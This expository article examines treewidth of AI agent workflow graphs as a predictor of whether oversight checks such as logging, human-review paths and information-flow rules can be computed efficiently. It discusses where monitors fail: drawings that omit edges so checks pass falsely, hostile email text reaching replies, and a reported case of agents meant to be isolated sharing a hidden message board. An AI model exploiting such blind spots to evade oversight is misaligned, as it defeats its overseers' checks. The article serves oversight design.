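# Graph Width of AI Agent Workflows as a Predictor of Tractable Oversight

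## Agent workflows, oversight checks and treewidth

An AI agent workflow is an arrangement of language models, software tools, data stores and people that pass work to one another to complete a task. An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by searching a database, filing a ticket or sending an email. An oversight check is a question that someone responsible for the workflow might ask about it. Some checks have a yes or no answer, such as whether private data can reach an outside tool or whether a human approves every payment. Others ask for a best choice, such as the smallest set of agents to log so that every message is seen by at least one of them.

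Many oversight checks can be stated as questions about a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some pairs of them. Some of these questions can be answered quickly on every graph, but for others the best known methods take exponentially longer in the worst case as the graph grows. Mathematicians have known since the early 1970s that many of these hard questions become easy when the graph is close enough to a tree, which is usually measured by its treewidth. One might therefore hope to compute the treewidth of a workflow's graph first and predict from that alone whether checking the workflow will be feasible.

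The obvious alternatives to treewidth as a predictor are measures of size. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify agent behaviour, identifies plan length and agent count as the two factors that increase the work of verification. Treewidth can rank workflows differently from both. A chain of 1,000 agents, each passing its work to the next, has treewidth 1, while ten agents that all talk to each other have treewidth 9. We don't yet know whether this difference matters in practice. The theorems about treewidth are well established, but no published study appears to have measured the treewidth of real agent workflows and compared it with the work needed to check them.

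### An office with eight vertices

LangChain's *Thinking in LangGraph*, a guide to a framework for building agents, describes a customer-support agent with seven steps: read the email, classify it, search the documentation, file a bug, draft a reply, get human review, and send the reply. The office below has the same outline, but separate agents handle several of the steps, and there is also a store of customer records. Its graph has eight vertices. The arrows are as follows.

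- The inbox passes mail to the lead agent.
- The lead agent passes work to the search agent, the bug agent or the writing agent.
- The search agent and the bug agent pass what they find to the writing agent.
- The customer records supply account details to the writing agent.
- The writing agent passes its draft to the human reviewer or straight to the send tool.
- The human reviewer passes approved drafts to the send tool.

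This is a workflow graph, whose vertices are agents, tools, stores or steps and whose edges are permitted transitions or data flows. An edge means that something may pass along it on some run, so the office has ten edges even though a single email will use only some of them. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition, used by a program that extracts such graphs from agent software. Each vertex has a kind (language model, tool, router, human and so on), each edge has a kind (direct, conditional, parallel or loop), and the graph has one entry and a set of exits.

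It is easy to check by hand whether everything that leaves the customer records passes the human reviewer before it reaches the send tool. With the reviewer crossed out, the send tool is still reachable from the records through the writing agent, so information can go out without review. Whether that is a fault depends on what the office wants. LangChain's design includes this shortcut deliberately, sending urgent, billing and complex cases to a person while the rest can go straight out.

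In the same office's delegation graph, an edge runs from each party that hands over a task or authority to the party that receives it. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a security model for chains of agents, includes only the transfer of authority in its definition. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, requires that allocating a task also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability. The office's graph has four edges, because the lead agent delegates to the search, bug and writing agents, and the writing agent delegates approval of a draft to the reviewer. The customer records are not in the graph because a database does not delegate.

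Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, warn against conflating the delegation graph with the graph of information flows. They say the delegation graph determines what authority is available for an action, while the information-flow graph determines whether the content that prompted the action should have been able to prompt it. For example, nobody in the office has delegated anything to a stranger who sends a hostile email, but the stranger's text still passes from the inbox through the lead agent into the draft.

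Conditions on such flows, called information-flow properties, fix which data may influence which agents, tools or outputs. A policy is the list of conditions the office wants to hold, including information-flow properties and others. *SPA* (2026), a system for securing agents that keep data between requests, separates confidentiality (sensitive data should not flow to destinations without authorization) from integrity (untrustworthy data should not influence actions that need trustworthy inputs). *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, lets data leave only if all recipients may read it. This confidentiality rule would suit the office because it would let a customer's record go to that customer and to nobody else outside.

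Integrity is more awkward here because incoming mail is untrusted but has to influence the reply. A rule against every path from the inbox to the send tool would therefore prevent all replies. *Flowsh* describes an alternative that requires one condition or the other. Data can then go to an unauthorized reader only if there is a guarantee that this does not happen under an adversary's influence.

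### Covering the office with bags

Treewidth ignores the direction of the edges. To define it, one covers the graph with overlapping sets of vertices, called bags, and joins the bags into a tree. The result is a tree decomposition if it meets three conditions:

1. Every vertex is in at least one bag.
2. For every edge, some bag contains both of its ends.
3. For every vertex, the bags that contain it form one connected piece of the tree.

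To get a decomposition's width, count the vertices in its largest bag and subtract one. A graph's treewidth is the lowest width among all its possible decompositions. Subtracting one is a convention that gives trees a treewidth of 1. Here, "width" alone means treewidth, whereas *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) defines the width of a multi-agent graph as its number of agents.

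The decomposition of the office graph can start at the inbox. The inbox's only edge goes to the lead agent, so the first bag holds those two, and no later bag needs the inbox. The lead agent still has uncovered edges, so the second bag keeps it and adds the search agent and the writing agent, which covers the three edges among them. The third bag replaces the search agent with the bug agent. All of the lead agent's edges are then covered, and only the writing agent carries over to the next bag.

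| Bag | Vertices | Edges it covers for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | inbox, lead agent | inbox–lead |
| 2 | lead agent, search agent, writing agent | lead–search, lead–writing, search–writing |
| 3 | lead agent, bug agent, writing agent | lead–bug, bug–writing |
| 4 | writing agent, customer records | records–writing |
| 5 | writing agent, human reviewer, send tool | writing–reviewer, writing–send, reviewer–send |

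Joined in this order, the bags form a path, which is a tree. Each of the ten edges has both ends together in at least one bag. The lead agent appears in bags 1 to 3 and the writing agent in bags 2 to 5, without gaps, and every other vertex appears in only one bag. The third condition forbids gaps, so a vertex that drops out cannot return in a later bag, and a method that processes the bags in order does not need to store it any longer.

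The largest bag has three members, so this decomposition has width 2. No decomposition has a smaller width, because the lead, search and writing agents form a triangle, and the three conditions imply that vertices which all share edges with each other must appear together in some bag. The office therefore has treewidth exactly 2.

A width is hard to interpret without knowing which graph it describes, because some small changes to the drawing alter it. An earlier version of LangChain's guide let the classifying step send a case straight to a person. With this route added as an edge from the lead agent to the reviewer, the width is still 2. LangChain's steps also read and write a shared state. If that state is drawn as a ninth vertex, it has an edge to every other vertex and must be added to the bags throughout, which raises the width to 3. The delegation graph is a tree, so its width is 1.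 But Surapani and colleagues count tools as part of that graph, and adding the send tool, which both the writing agent and the reviewer can call, creates a triangle and raises the width to 2.

Some standard graphs give a feel for the scale:

- A tree with at least one edge has width 1. One bag per edge is enough.
- A cycle has width 2. Keep one vertex in every bag and walk round the rest two at a time.
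- An $n$-by-$n$ grid has width $n$ (for $n$ of at least 2). Number the vertices column by column and slide a window of $n+1$ consecutive vertices along; that no decomposition beats this is harder to prove.
- A complete graph on $n$ vertices, in which every pair shares an edge, has width $n-1$. Everything has to sit in one bag.

Limiting how many partners each agent has does not guarantee a small width. No vertex in a 32-by-32 grid has more than four neighbours, yet the grid has width 32, the same as a workflow of 33 agents that all talk to each other. By contrast, a workflow with one lead agent and 1,000 workers has width 1 if the workers never talk among themselves.

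### What a small width can save

Suppose an overseer has to mark each vertex "logged" or "not logged", subject to some rule about neighbours. Eight vertices allow $2^8 = 256$ combinations, and a thousand allow $2^{1000}$, a number with 302 digits. A method that works along a tree decomposition takes one bag at a time and tracks only the choices inside it, because the finished part of the graph connects to the rest only through that bag. With three vertices per bag, there are eight combinations per bag and about 8,000 in total for a graph of a thousand vertices. Courcelle's theorem extends this kind of saving to every graph property that can be written in monadic second-order logic.

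The 18 workflows that Xavier and colleagues wrote for their benchmark have between 5 and 12 vertices each, so a laptop can try every combination. Width starts to matter for workflows with hundreds of vertices.

The logging question is the classical vertex cover problem of finding the smallest set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. The office needs three vertices, for instance the lead agent, the writing agent and the reviewer. Two are too few because the edges inbox–lead, records–writing and reviewer–send have no ends in common, so each needs its own vertex. On general graphs the problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size) would yield such a method for every problem whose solutions are quick to verify. Most researchers believe that vertex cover has no polynomial-time method.

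NP-hardness describes the worst graphs of each size, but an overseer has one particular graph. Fomin, Lokshtanov and colleagues observe in *Parameterized Algorithms* that the inputs people want to solve rarely resemble an algorithm's worst cases, so worst-case estimates can be far too pessimistic. Downey and Thilikos (2011) argue in *Confronting Intractability via Parameters* that real-life inputs always have structure beyond their size. Similarly, Dalcy argues in a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong that parameters such as treewidth describe how hard a problem is better than a single worst case does.

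Parameterized complexity develops this idea by measuring running time in terms of the input size $n$ and a second number $k$, the parameter. The parameter can be the width of the graph, the number of agents one is willing to log, or anything else about the input that seems relevant. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time $f(k) \cdot n^c$, where $f$ may be any computable function but the exponent $c$ does not depend on $k$. It is in the class XP if some algorithm solves it in time $f(k) \cdot n^{g(k)}$, which is polynomial for each fixed $k$, but with an exponent that may grow with $k$. The following comparison of the two running times assumes a graph of 1,000 vertices and a machine that does a billion steps a second.

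| Running time | $k = 3$ | $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| $2^k \cdot n$ (FPT) | 8,000 steps, 8 microseconds | about 1 million steps, 1 millisecond |
| $n^k$ (XP) | 1 billion steps, 1 second | $10^{30}$ steps, about 30 trillion years |

Vertex cover is FPT when $k$ is the number of vertices one may choose. The algorithm picks any edge with neither end logged. At least one end must be logged, so it tries the first and, if that fails, the second. Each choice uses one of the $k$ places, so there are at most about $2^k$ branches. In the textbook *Parameterized Algorithms* (not the chapter of the same name by Fomin and colleagues), Cygan, Fomin and colleagues (2016) work this out for 1,000 vertices and $k = 10$. Trying every group of ten would take about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ attempts, while the branching method needs roughly ten million operations, which take a laptop a fraction of a second.

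A slightly different problem is to choose $k$ agents so that every other agent is adjacent to a chosen one, as an overseer might when posting auditors who can watch their neighbours. The office needs two, the lead agent and the writing agent. This is the dominating set problem, and Downey and Thilikos know of no algorithm for it significantly better than trying every group of $k$ agents, which takes time of about $n^k$. An overseer might describe this check and the earlier one in nearly the same words, but at $k = 10$ the earlier one is trivial and this one is hopeless, at least on graphs with no helpful structure.

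Dominating set is W[1]-hard for this parameter, so researchers believe it is not FPT. W[1]-hardness is defined using independent set, the problem of finding $k$ vertices with no edges between them. *Structural Parameterization of Steiner Tree Packing* (2025) defines a problem as W[1]-hard if one can translate every case of independent set into it in FPT time, with a new parameter no larger than some function of the old one. An FPT algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would then give one for independent set, and researchers believe none exists, though this is unproven. Downey and Thilikos point out that a proof that dominating set is not FPT would also prove that P differs from NP.

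Labels such as FPT and W[1]-hard apply to a problem together with a parameter. Fomin and colleagues give the example of searching for $k$ vertices that all share edges with one another. This search is W[1]-hard when the parameter is $k$, but FPT when the parameter is the largest number of neighbours that any vertex has. It is feasible with up to 20 neighbours, even on very large graphs. A problem can also stay hard when the parameter is a small constant. For example, sorting agents into isolated compartments so that no two conflicting agents share one is graph colouring, which is NP-hard even with only three compartments.

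An FPT problem can also take too long to solve in practice. With $2^k \cdot n$ steps and 1,000 vertices, $k = 50$ takes about 36 years on the machine in the table, and for some problems $f$ grows far faster than $2^k$. Cygan and colleagues therefore want a useful parameter to meet two requirements. The problem should be FPT for that parameter, and there should be some reason to think the parameter is small on the inputs that arise in the application. For treewidth and agent workflows, theorems settle the first requirement separately for each check. The second is an empirical claim about how people build these systems, and it currently has much weaker support.

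### Three meanings of "tractable oversight"

People who call oversight tractable may mean that an algorithm finishes, that a human can follow the result, or that the result accurately describes the agents. The theorems about width concern only the first, because they bound the number of steps an algorithm takes. Xavier and colleagues give a practical example of this first sense. Their structural checks, which do not use width, took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial workflow graph with 5,000 vertices.

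How easily a person can follow the result depends a good deal on the check. When a workflow fails one of the checks in Xavier and colleagues' program, the program prints a path that demonstrates the fault. In their example, a developer adds a drafting step for ordinary emails and forgets to connect it to the sending step. The program lists the route from the start through the classifier and the router to the draft, where the work gets stuck, and anyone can read that list. A pass is harder to explain because there is no single faulty path to show, and a method that works along a tree decomposition produces a table of combinations for each bag. A small width keeps each table short, which might help a patient reader, but that is a guess. Surapani and colleagues also want oversight to let a person delegate a bounded task, see what was done with the authority, intervene while the workflow is running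 and contest the result afterwards, none of which is guaranteed by a fast algorithm.

Truth about the agents is the most demanding of the three, and *Agentproof* mostly shows where the program falls short of it. The program does not check what a language model writes. If the framework adds an agent during a run, the graph that passed the check is no longer the graph in operation. For one framework, the program identifies a human-review step by looking for "human" in its name, so it misclassifies the step if the developer called it something else. The program may also give false warnings, because it treats every conditional edge as one that a run could take, and Xavier and colleagues have not measured how many warnings concern paths that never occur.

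The result also depends on how the check is worded. The paper's simplest test for human oversight checks only whether the graph contains a human vertex. The office passes this test, although customer records can reach the send tool without review. The stricter version, which searches for a path that avoids every human, would detect this. Neither version can show that the reviewer reads the drafts.

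## Drawing the graph of an agent system

To measure the width of an agent system, one first has to decide what its vertices and edges represent, and the software rarely determines this. A run of 1,000 agents that Anthropic described in November 2026 has width 1, 3 or 999, depending on how one draws the graph. All three graphs are accurate, but they are useful for different questions.

### Control flow, data flow or delegation

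An edge can show control flow (one step may run after another), data flow (one agent can read what another produced) or delegation. *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that only a data-flow graph would reveal. A system plans a user's trip abroad with a flight agent, a visa agent and an itinerary agent. The flight agent picks a route with a stopover in another country, but the visa agent never receives this information, so the itinerary leaves out a transit visa.

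Suppose the three agents run one after another. The control-flow graph is then a path from flights to visas to itinerary, which suggests that the visa agent had the flight details. The data-flow graph shows what went wrong, because the flight and visa agents each have an edge to the itinerary agent but none to each other. Both graphs have width 1, so comparing their widths would not have revealed the problem.

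Which graph to draw depends on what the overseer wants to know. The control-flow graph shows whether a person signs off before each payment, the data-flow graph shows whether private data can reach an outside tool, and the delegation graph shows on whose authority an agent issued a refund. The office graph mixes control flow and data flow, but this does little harm because the work and the data mostly follow the same paths there.

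Data-flow drawings leave out some connections by convention. In Gong and colleagues' definition, every agent can see the user's request, but the request has no edges. An overseer who worries about hostile instructions in the request should add it as a vertex joined to all three agents, which raises the width of the trip planner from 1 to 2. A path in the graph also doesn't guarantee that information arrives intact, because each agent forwards its own answer rather than the material it read. A confidentiality check based on the graph will therefore flag some leaks that will never happen, and a check that a warning reaches the reviewer may pass even though the warning gets lost along the way.

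### What counts as a vertex

In LangGraph, the framework the office borrowed its outline from, a vertex is a function that reads the shared state, does some work and returns updates. According to LangChain's *Graph API*, a vertex is also the unit that the framework saves and retries, and a fixed chain of tool calls does not need its own vertex. One vertex may therefore contain a search, a calculation and an outgoing email.

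Coarse drawings like this make a system look simpler than it is. Merging two adjacent vertices never raises the width, because the merged vertex can replace either one in the old bags, and the bags containing it stay connected because some old bag held both. But merging can hide information that a check needs. If the office merged its writing agent and its send tool, nobody could tell from the graph whether a draft went to the reviewer before it was sent.

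Merging vertices that are not adjacent can raise the width. For example, if four tasks form a chain and the same agent does the first and the last, the graph with one vertex per task is a path of width 1, but the graph with one vertex per agent is a triangle of width 2. Using one vertex per agent is right if the agent might remember something from its first task when it does its last.

A shared store allows the most choice in how to draw it. Drawing it as a single vertex raises the width by at most one, because one can add that vertex to every bag. Drawing it as direct links between its $m$ users creates a complete graph among them, so the width is at least $m-1$. However, the single vertex can show false routes when the store has access rules. If one agent writes to a table that only the auditor can read, the graph still has a path from that agent through the store to every other user of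 the store. Giving each table its own vertex fixes this but increases the width.

LangGraph's shared state consists of named slots called channels. LangChain says that a step can write to any channel, including those outside its declared input, so the graph needs an edge from each step to every channel, not just the ones it declares. With five channels and 30 steps, there are 150 edges between steps and channels, and the graph's width is at least 5.

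### Reading the graph out of a framework

Drawing a large workflow by hand is slow and error-prone, so the program by Xavier and colleagues extracts the graph from the developer's code. It handles four frameworks that expose rather different things: LangGraph, CrewAI, Microsoft's AutoGen, and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK).

| Framework | What the developer writes | Vertices in the extracted graph | Source of the edges |
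|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | steps and the links between them | steps | declared links and routing rules |
| CrewAI | a list of tasks | tasks | task order or a manager's routing, plus tasks that depend on other tasks for context |
| AutoGen | a team of agents that take turns to speak | speakers | who may speak after whom |
| Google ADK | agents nested in sequential, parallel and loop groups | agents and groups | the nesting |

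A CrewAI graph mixes control flow with data flow, while an AutoGen graph shows only the order of turns. Ten AutoGen agents that speak in rotation form a cycle, which has width 2. If each agent also reads the whole conversation, the data-flow graph of the same team is complete and has width 9. Differences in width between frameworks are therefore partly due to different drawing conventions.

ADK's nesting keeps the width low automatically. If every group has one entry and one exit, the width is at most 2 at any depth of nesting, because the bags that connect a group to the rest of the graph need to include only two of the group's nodes, its entry and its exit. But developers no longer have to nest, because Google's *Agent Development Kit (ADK) 2.0* can also run workflows as graphs, with routing, loops and steps created during the run. Google's *ADK 2 Orchestration*, a tutorial for the new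 version, takes the solid lines of its diagram directly from the list of edges in the running code.

On 27 test cases, Xavier and colleagues' extractors found every vertex and edge and invented none. These cases are small stand-ins written for testing, so they reveal little about messy production code. The main source of error was labeling LangGraph steps as human by searching for "human" in their names, which can miss a real reviewer. The search could also mislabel a step such as "humanize_reply", in which a language model makes the text friendlier. This error is more dangerous because a search for routes that avoid every human would then skip the routes through that step. Xavier and colleagues plan to look instead for the markers that tell LangGraph to pause a run. They expect explicit labels from developers to be the most reliable, but developers would have to adopt them. None of these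 errors affects the width, which doesn't depend on labels.

Errors in the edges do affect the width, and LangGraph's drawings can show too many edges or too few. A conditional edge calls a function to choose the next step. If the developer doesn't declare which steps the function can choose, the drawing assumes it could choose any of them, according to LangChain's *add_conditional_edges*. In the office, this would give the lead agent new edges to the reviewer and the send tool, among others, and raise the width from 2 to 3. If every step had such a function, the drawing would be a complete graph. A step can also use a Command object to update the shared state and choose the next step at the same time. LangGraph draws these edges from the developer's annotations, so a forgotten annotation can leave real routes out of the drawing.

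When an overseer checks that something never reaches the send tool, an extra edge in the drawing causes at worst a false alarm, but a missing edge can make the check pass when it should fail. The opposite holds when checking that every case eventually reaches an exit, because an extra edge can hide a dead end. An overseer who runs both checks on one drawing should know whether it errs by adding edges or omitting them.

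Xavier and colleagues do not report widths, but their counts of vertices and edges limit the possible widths. Their incident-response workflow in LangGraph has eight vertices and eight edges. A tree on eight vertices has seven edges, and each extra edge raises the width by at most one, so this workflow has width 1 or 2 if it is connected. Their change-control workflow in AutoGen has six vertices and five edges, so if it is connected, it is a tree and has width 1. Across all 18 workflows in the benchmark, the average number of edges equals the average number of vertices. This weakly suggests that workflows have small widths, but the researchers wrote these examples themselves, and the drawings show the steps without the stores they share.

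### Delegations and their limits

These extractors were built for steps and turns, and they do not record whose authority an agent uses. For that, one can turn to recent work on authorization. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, distinguish six types of delegation to agents:

- Full delegation lets the agent act for the delegator without constraints.
- Scoped delegation covers only some of the delegator's actions or resources.
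- Conditional delegation holds only in certain circumstances, such as within one region.
- Depth-bounded delegation limits how many times the authority may be passed on. With a bound of $K=0$ the agent may not delegate further, and with $K=1$ one more handover is allowed.
- Temporal delegation has a start or an expiry time.
- Group delegation needs the approval of several parties, for example three out of five managers.

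In the office, a bound of $K=0$ on the lead agent's delegation to the writing agent would stop the writing agent from delegating the approval of drafts. Ibrahim and Li's scheme would reject the edge from the writing agent to the reviewer even without that bound, because it allows delegation only to agents and the reviewer is a person. The office would have to express the review as a condition on sending.

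Limiting the depth of delegation does not limit the graph's width. If 20 users each delegate to the same 20 agents with $K=0$, no chain of delegations is longer than one edge, yet the graph has width 20. A long chain of handovers has width 1. Group delegation can also raise the width. If five managers jointly approve the delegations to hundreds of agents, each manager needs an edge to every agent, which gives a width of 5. Conditional and temporal delegations create edges that exist only some of the time. The safe choice is to draw them all. Deleting edges never raises the width, so the graph at any moment is at most as wide as the drawing.

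### A thousand agents drawn three ways

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) describes how a lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Anthropic told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to check with the lead if a task was unclear. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine without internet access. Its only connection to the outside was a gateway, which called the language model and passed requests on to two shared stores. A Git repository held the proof files and plans. A database held instructions, tasks and notes, and the agents used it to claim tasks, share what they had learned and log finished work.

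Zhang and colleagues compute no widths. The three drawings that follow, and their widths, are a new analysis of the system that they describe.

The first graph shows the physical connections. The gateway has an edge to each of the 1,000 agents, to the language model, to the repository and to the database, and there are no other edges. This is a star, which is a tree, so the width is 1. The graph is useful for questions about the system's boundary. Removing the gateway disconnects every agent from everything else, so a log kept there would capture all traffic between the sandboxes and the outside. But the graph doesn't show how one agent's mistake might spread to another, because every pair of agents is connected in the same way, through the gateway.

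The graph of how mistakes spread omits the gateway and shows the connections that pass through it. The lead, the repository and the database are hubs, each with an edge to all 999 helpers, and the lead also has edges to the repository and the database. We can make one bag for each helper, containing that helper and the three hubs, and arrange the 999 bags in a row. The bags cover every edge, and each has four members, so the width is at most 3.

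No decomposition has width less than 3. Merging one helper into the repository gives the repository that helper's edge to the database. The lead, the repository, the database and any one of the other helpers then all share edges with one another, so some bag must hold all four, and the merged graph has width at least 3. Merging adjacent vertices never raises the width, so the original drawing also has width at least 3.

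In this graph, an overseer must guard three places to stop a false note from passing from one helper to another, since guarding only two leaves a route open. The width depends on the assumptions behind the graph. If the lead's instructions travel only through the database, the lead becomes an ordinary user of the two stores and the width drops to 2. If the instructions, tasks and notes are separate vertices and the lead keeps its direct edges, there are five hubs and the width is 5.

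The remaining drawing has only the agents as vertices, with an edge between any two that can read each other's entries. If every agent can read every entry, as one would expect of a database for sharing notes, then every pair shares an edge, all 1,000 agents must be in one bag, and the width is 999. This drawing is meant for questions about pairs, such as whether the agent that checks a proof could have read the notes of the agent that wrote it. Here the answer is always yes, so the drawing is informative only when a log can be used to limit the edges to pairs that actually read each other's entries.

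| Drawing | Vertices | Edges | Width | Fewest vertices to log so that every edge has a logged end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gateway | 1,004 | 1,003 | 1 | 1 |
| Three hubs | 1,002 | 2,999 | 3 | 3 |
| Direct links | 1,000 | 499,500 | 999 | 999 |

The last column shows the answer to the logging check from the office, which varies as much as the width does. An overseer would log the gateway in one case, the lead and the two stores in another, and all agents but one in the third. The choice of drawing therefore affects what the check recommends as well as how long it takes. The last row also shows that width can be a poor predictor of difficulty. A method that works through the bags would face up to $2^{1000}$ combinations, but it is easy to see that in a complete graph the overseer can log every agent except one.

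For most questions about the spread of information, the three hubs are the best starting point. They show the channels an overseer could guard, and the width stays at 3 whether there are 999 helpers or a million.

### Graphs that change during a run

All of this assumes that the graph is known before the run starts. Google's tutorial sorts workflows by how much of the graph is known in advance. In some, the developer can draw the flow before the input arrives, and the width of that drawing is the width of the system if the edges are right. In others, the developer knows the team, but each request uses a subset of it. No single run will be wider than a drawing of every agent and every permitted link. In the rest, the shape of the work depends on the input. For these, Google offers ordinary program code with loops and recursion, which it describes as "difficult or impossible to represent in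 static graphs".

Some changes during a run barely raise the width. LangGraph's Send feature runs the same step once for each item in a list, whose length may be unknown until the run. The declared graph might show a planner, a worker and a collector in a row, with width 1. If the run creates 500 copies of the worker, each connected to the planner and the collector, the width is 2, and more copies would not raise it.

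Gong and colleagues change the wiring deliberately. After a workflow has run, their system looks for evidence that one agent had and another needed, adds a single edge to deliver it, and reruns the affected agents. A trained model then decides whether to keep the new answer. This raised scores on a benchmark of web tool use by 8.0% over the fixed workflow, so developers have a reason to want such edges. A single new edge raises the width by at most one, but the graph of every edge the system might add is a complete graph. It is therefore better for an overseer to check the graph of each run as it arises than to try to approve all possible edges in advance.

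Graph width is harder to bound when agents plan their own work. Ibrahim and Li argue that nobody can specify such a system's boundary at design time, because agents discover tools and other agents while they run. Their authorization graph therefore changes as delegations begin and end. An enforced rule can still limit the width before the graph is known. If each new agent may communicate only with the agent that created it and with $s$ fixed stores, the width is at most $s+1$, because the agents form a tree and one can add the stores to every bag.

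An overseer might prefer to wait until the run is over and draw the graph from the logs. That can work for the order of events, but it generally fails for delegation. Suppose a user gives one agent two jobs at the same time, and the agent reads a document. The log entry looks the same whichever job the agent was doing. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that if the recorded fields do not identify the delegation, more than one assignment of actions to delegations fits the same log. (The two assignments in their worked example are in fact identical, because all the actions in one tool belong to the same trace, but the general argument does not need the example.)

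The theorem nearly restates its assumption, but it rules out solving the problem by numbering the sessions. One delegation can produce several sessions when agents retry, and a flat number does not show which delegation led to which. Mishra and Sharad therefore keep an authority graph separate from the execution graph, and use a gateway to attach the delegation to each tool call as it happens.

Logs and declared graphs can also both miss a channel that nobody intended. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another shared a message board in July 2026. Width is a poor way to detect such a channel, because a set of isolated agents has width 0 and a hidden store that connects all of them raises it only to 1.

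## Computing the width and choosing a measure

Finding a good tree decomposition by inspection is difficult for graphs with more than a dozen or so vertices. A mechanical method that removes vertices one at a time gives an upper bound on the width of any graph.

### Removing vertices one at a time

To compute the width, we ignore edge directions and remove the vertices one at a time in a chosen order, called an elimination order. Before removing each vertex, we add an edge between any two of its remaining neighbours that don't already share one. The vertex and its remaining neighbours form a bag. Krone (2026), in *SAT-Driven Exact Treewidth via Safe Separators and Structure-Aware Encodings*, explains how to link these bags into a tree decomposition by joining each vertex's bag to the bag of whichever remaining neighbour is removed next. The width of the decomposition is the largest number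 of remaining neighbours that any vertex has when it is removed. Every order therefore gives an upper bound on the treewidth, and at least one order gives it exactly.

The order in which vertices are removed can greatly change the bound on the width. *Nonparametric autoregressive estimation of probability distributions with parallel gradient boosting* (2026) illustrates this with a star, a graph in which one central vertex is joined to each of the others. For a lead agent with 1,000 workers, removing the lead first gives a bound of 1,000, while removing it last gives 1.

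Two simple rules usually avoid such mistakes. The min-degree rule removes a vertex with the fewest remaining neighbours, and the min-fill rule removes a vertex that requires the fewest new edges. *A contraction-recursive algorithm for treewidth* (Tamaki, 2023) describes both as fast, with bounds often close to the true treewidth. Both rules break ties arbitrarily, as *ReFill* (2025) points out, so running them several times and keeping the lowest bound can help.

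Suppose the office grants three more permissions. The bug agent and the human reviewer may now read the customer records, and the lead agent may send urgent cases straight to the reviewer. The graph still has eight vertices, but it now has 13 edges. The min-degree rule can remove the vertices in this order:

| Vertex removed | Remaining neighbours | Edge added |
|---|---|---|
| inbox | lead | none |
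| search agent | lead, writing | none |
| send tool | writing, reviewer | none |
| bug agent | lead, writing, records | lead–records |
| customer records | lead, writing, reviewer | none |
| lead agent | writing, reviewer | none |
| human reviewer | writing | none |
| writing agent | none | none |

No vertex had more than three neighbours when it was removed, so the width is at most 3. The min-fill rule allows the same order. Starting with the writing agent would have given a bound of 6, because it has six neighbours.

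### Proving a lower bound

Showing that the width is exactly 3 also requires a lower bound. A clique is a set of vertices that all share edges with one another. Some bag must contain the whole clique, so a graph with a clique of four vertices has width at least 3. The expanded office has no such clique, but merging the bug agent with the customer records creates one. The merged vertex shares edges with the lead agent, the writing agent and the reviewer, which all share edges with each other. Merging adjacent vertices never raises the width, so the original office also has width at least 3. A clique obtained by merging adjacent vertices and deleting others is called a clique minor.

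A program can look for such bounds with minor-min-width, the rule Krone uses. It repeatedly takes a vertex with the fewest neighbours, records how many it has, and merges it into one of them. The highest number recorded is a lower bound, because the first vertex in any elimination order has at least as many neighbours as the vertex with the fewest. In the expanded office, the rule records 1, 2 and 2 for the inbox, the search agent and the send tool. Each of the remaining five vertices then has at least three neighbours, so the lower bound is 3. This matches the upper bound, so no further search is needed.

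Clique minors are much less useful on grids. Grids can be drawn without crossing edges, so they have no clique minor with five vertices. Clique minors therefore give a lower bound of at most 3 for a 32-by-32 grid, whose width is 32.

A bramble can prove the correct value. It is a collection of connected vertex sets in which every two sets either overlap or have an edge between them. If it takes at least $k$ vertices to hit every set, the width is at least $k-1$. In the grid, each set can be a cross made of one full row and one full column. Any two crosses overlap. Any 31 vertices miss some row and some column, so they miss the cross formed by that row and column. Hitting every cross therefore takes at least 32 vertices, and the width is at least 31. Forming the crosses within the first 31 rows and columns, then adding the last row and the rest of the last column as two more sets, raises this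 lower bound to 32.

The number of edges gives a cruder lower bound that needs no search. In an elimination order of width $k$, removing each vertex deletes at most $k$ edges, so a graph on $n$ vertices has at most $kn$ edges. A workflow with 100 steps and 2,000 permitted transitions therefore has width at least 20.

### The cost of an exact answer

If the upper and lower bounds differ, finding the exact width can take a long time. Deciding whether a graph has width at most $k$ is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed decomposition is quick to check. *Treewidth is NP-Complete on Cubic Graphs* (Bodlaender, Bonnet and colleagues, 2025) proves that this remains true when every vertex has exactly three neighbours. Limiting each agent to three partners would therefore not make the width easy to compute.

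Bonnet (2024), in *Treewidth Inapproximability and Tight ETH Lower Bound*, proves that estimating the width to within a factor of 1.00005 is NP-hard. This does not rule out useful estimates, since at a width of 20 that factor is an error of only a thousandth of a vertex. Bonnet also proves that computing the width exactly takes time exponential in the number of vertices $n$ in the worst case, assuming the Exponential-Time Hypothesis (that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time). The following table gives the main running times that Bonnet lists for a graph of width $k$.

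| What the algorithm finds | Running time |
|---|---|
| exact width | about $1.7347^n$ |
| exact width | $2^{O(k^3)} \cdot n$ |
| exact width | $2^{O(k^2)} \cdot n^4$ |
| width within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ | $2^{O(k \log k/\varepsilon)} \cdot n^4$ |
| width within a factor of 2 | $2^{O(k)} \cdot n$ |
| width within a factor of order $\sqrt{\log k}$ | polynomial in $n$ |

Computing treewidth is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) when the parameter is the treewidth $k$ itself. Whether an exact algorithm can run in time $2^{O(k)}$ times a polynomial is still a major open question, according to *Treewidth Parameterized by Feedback Vertex Number* (2025).

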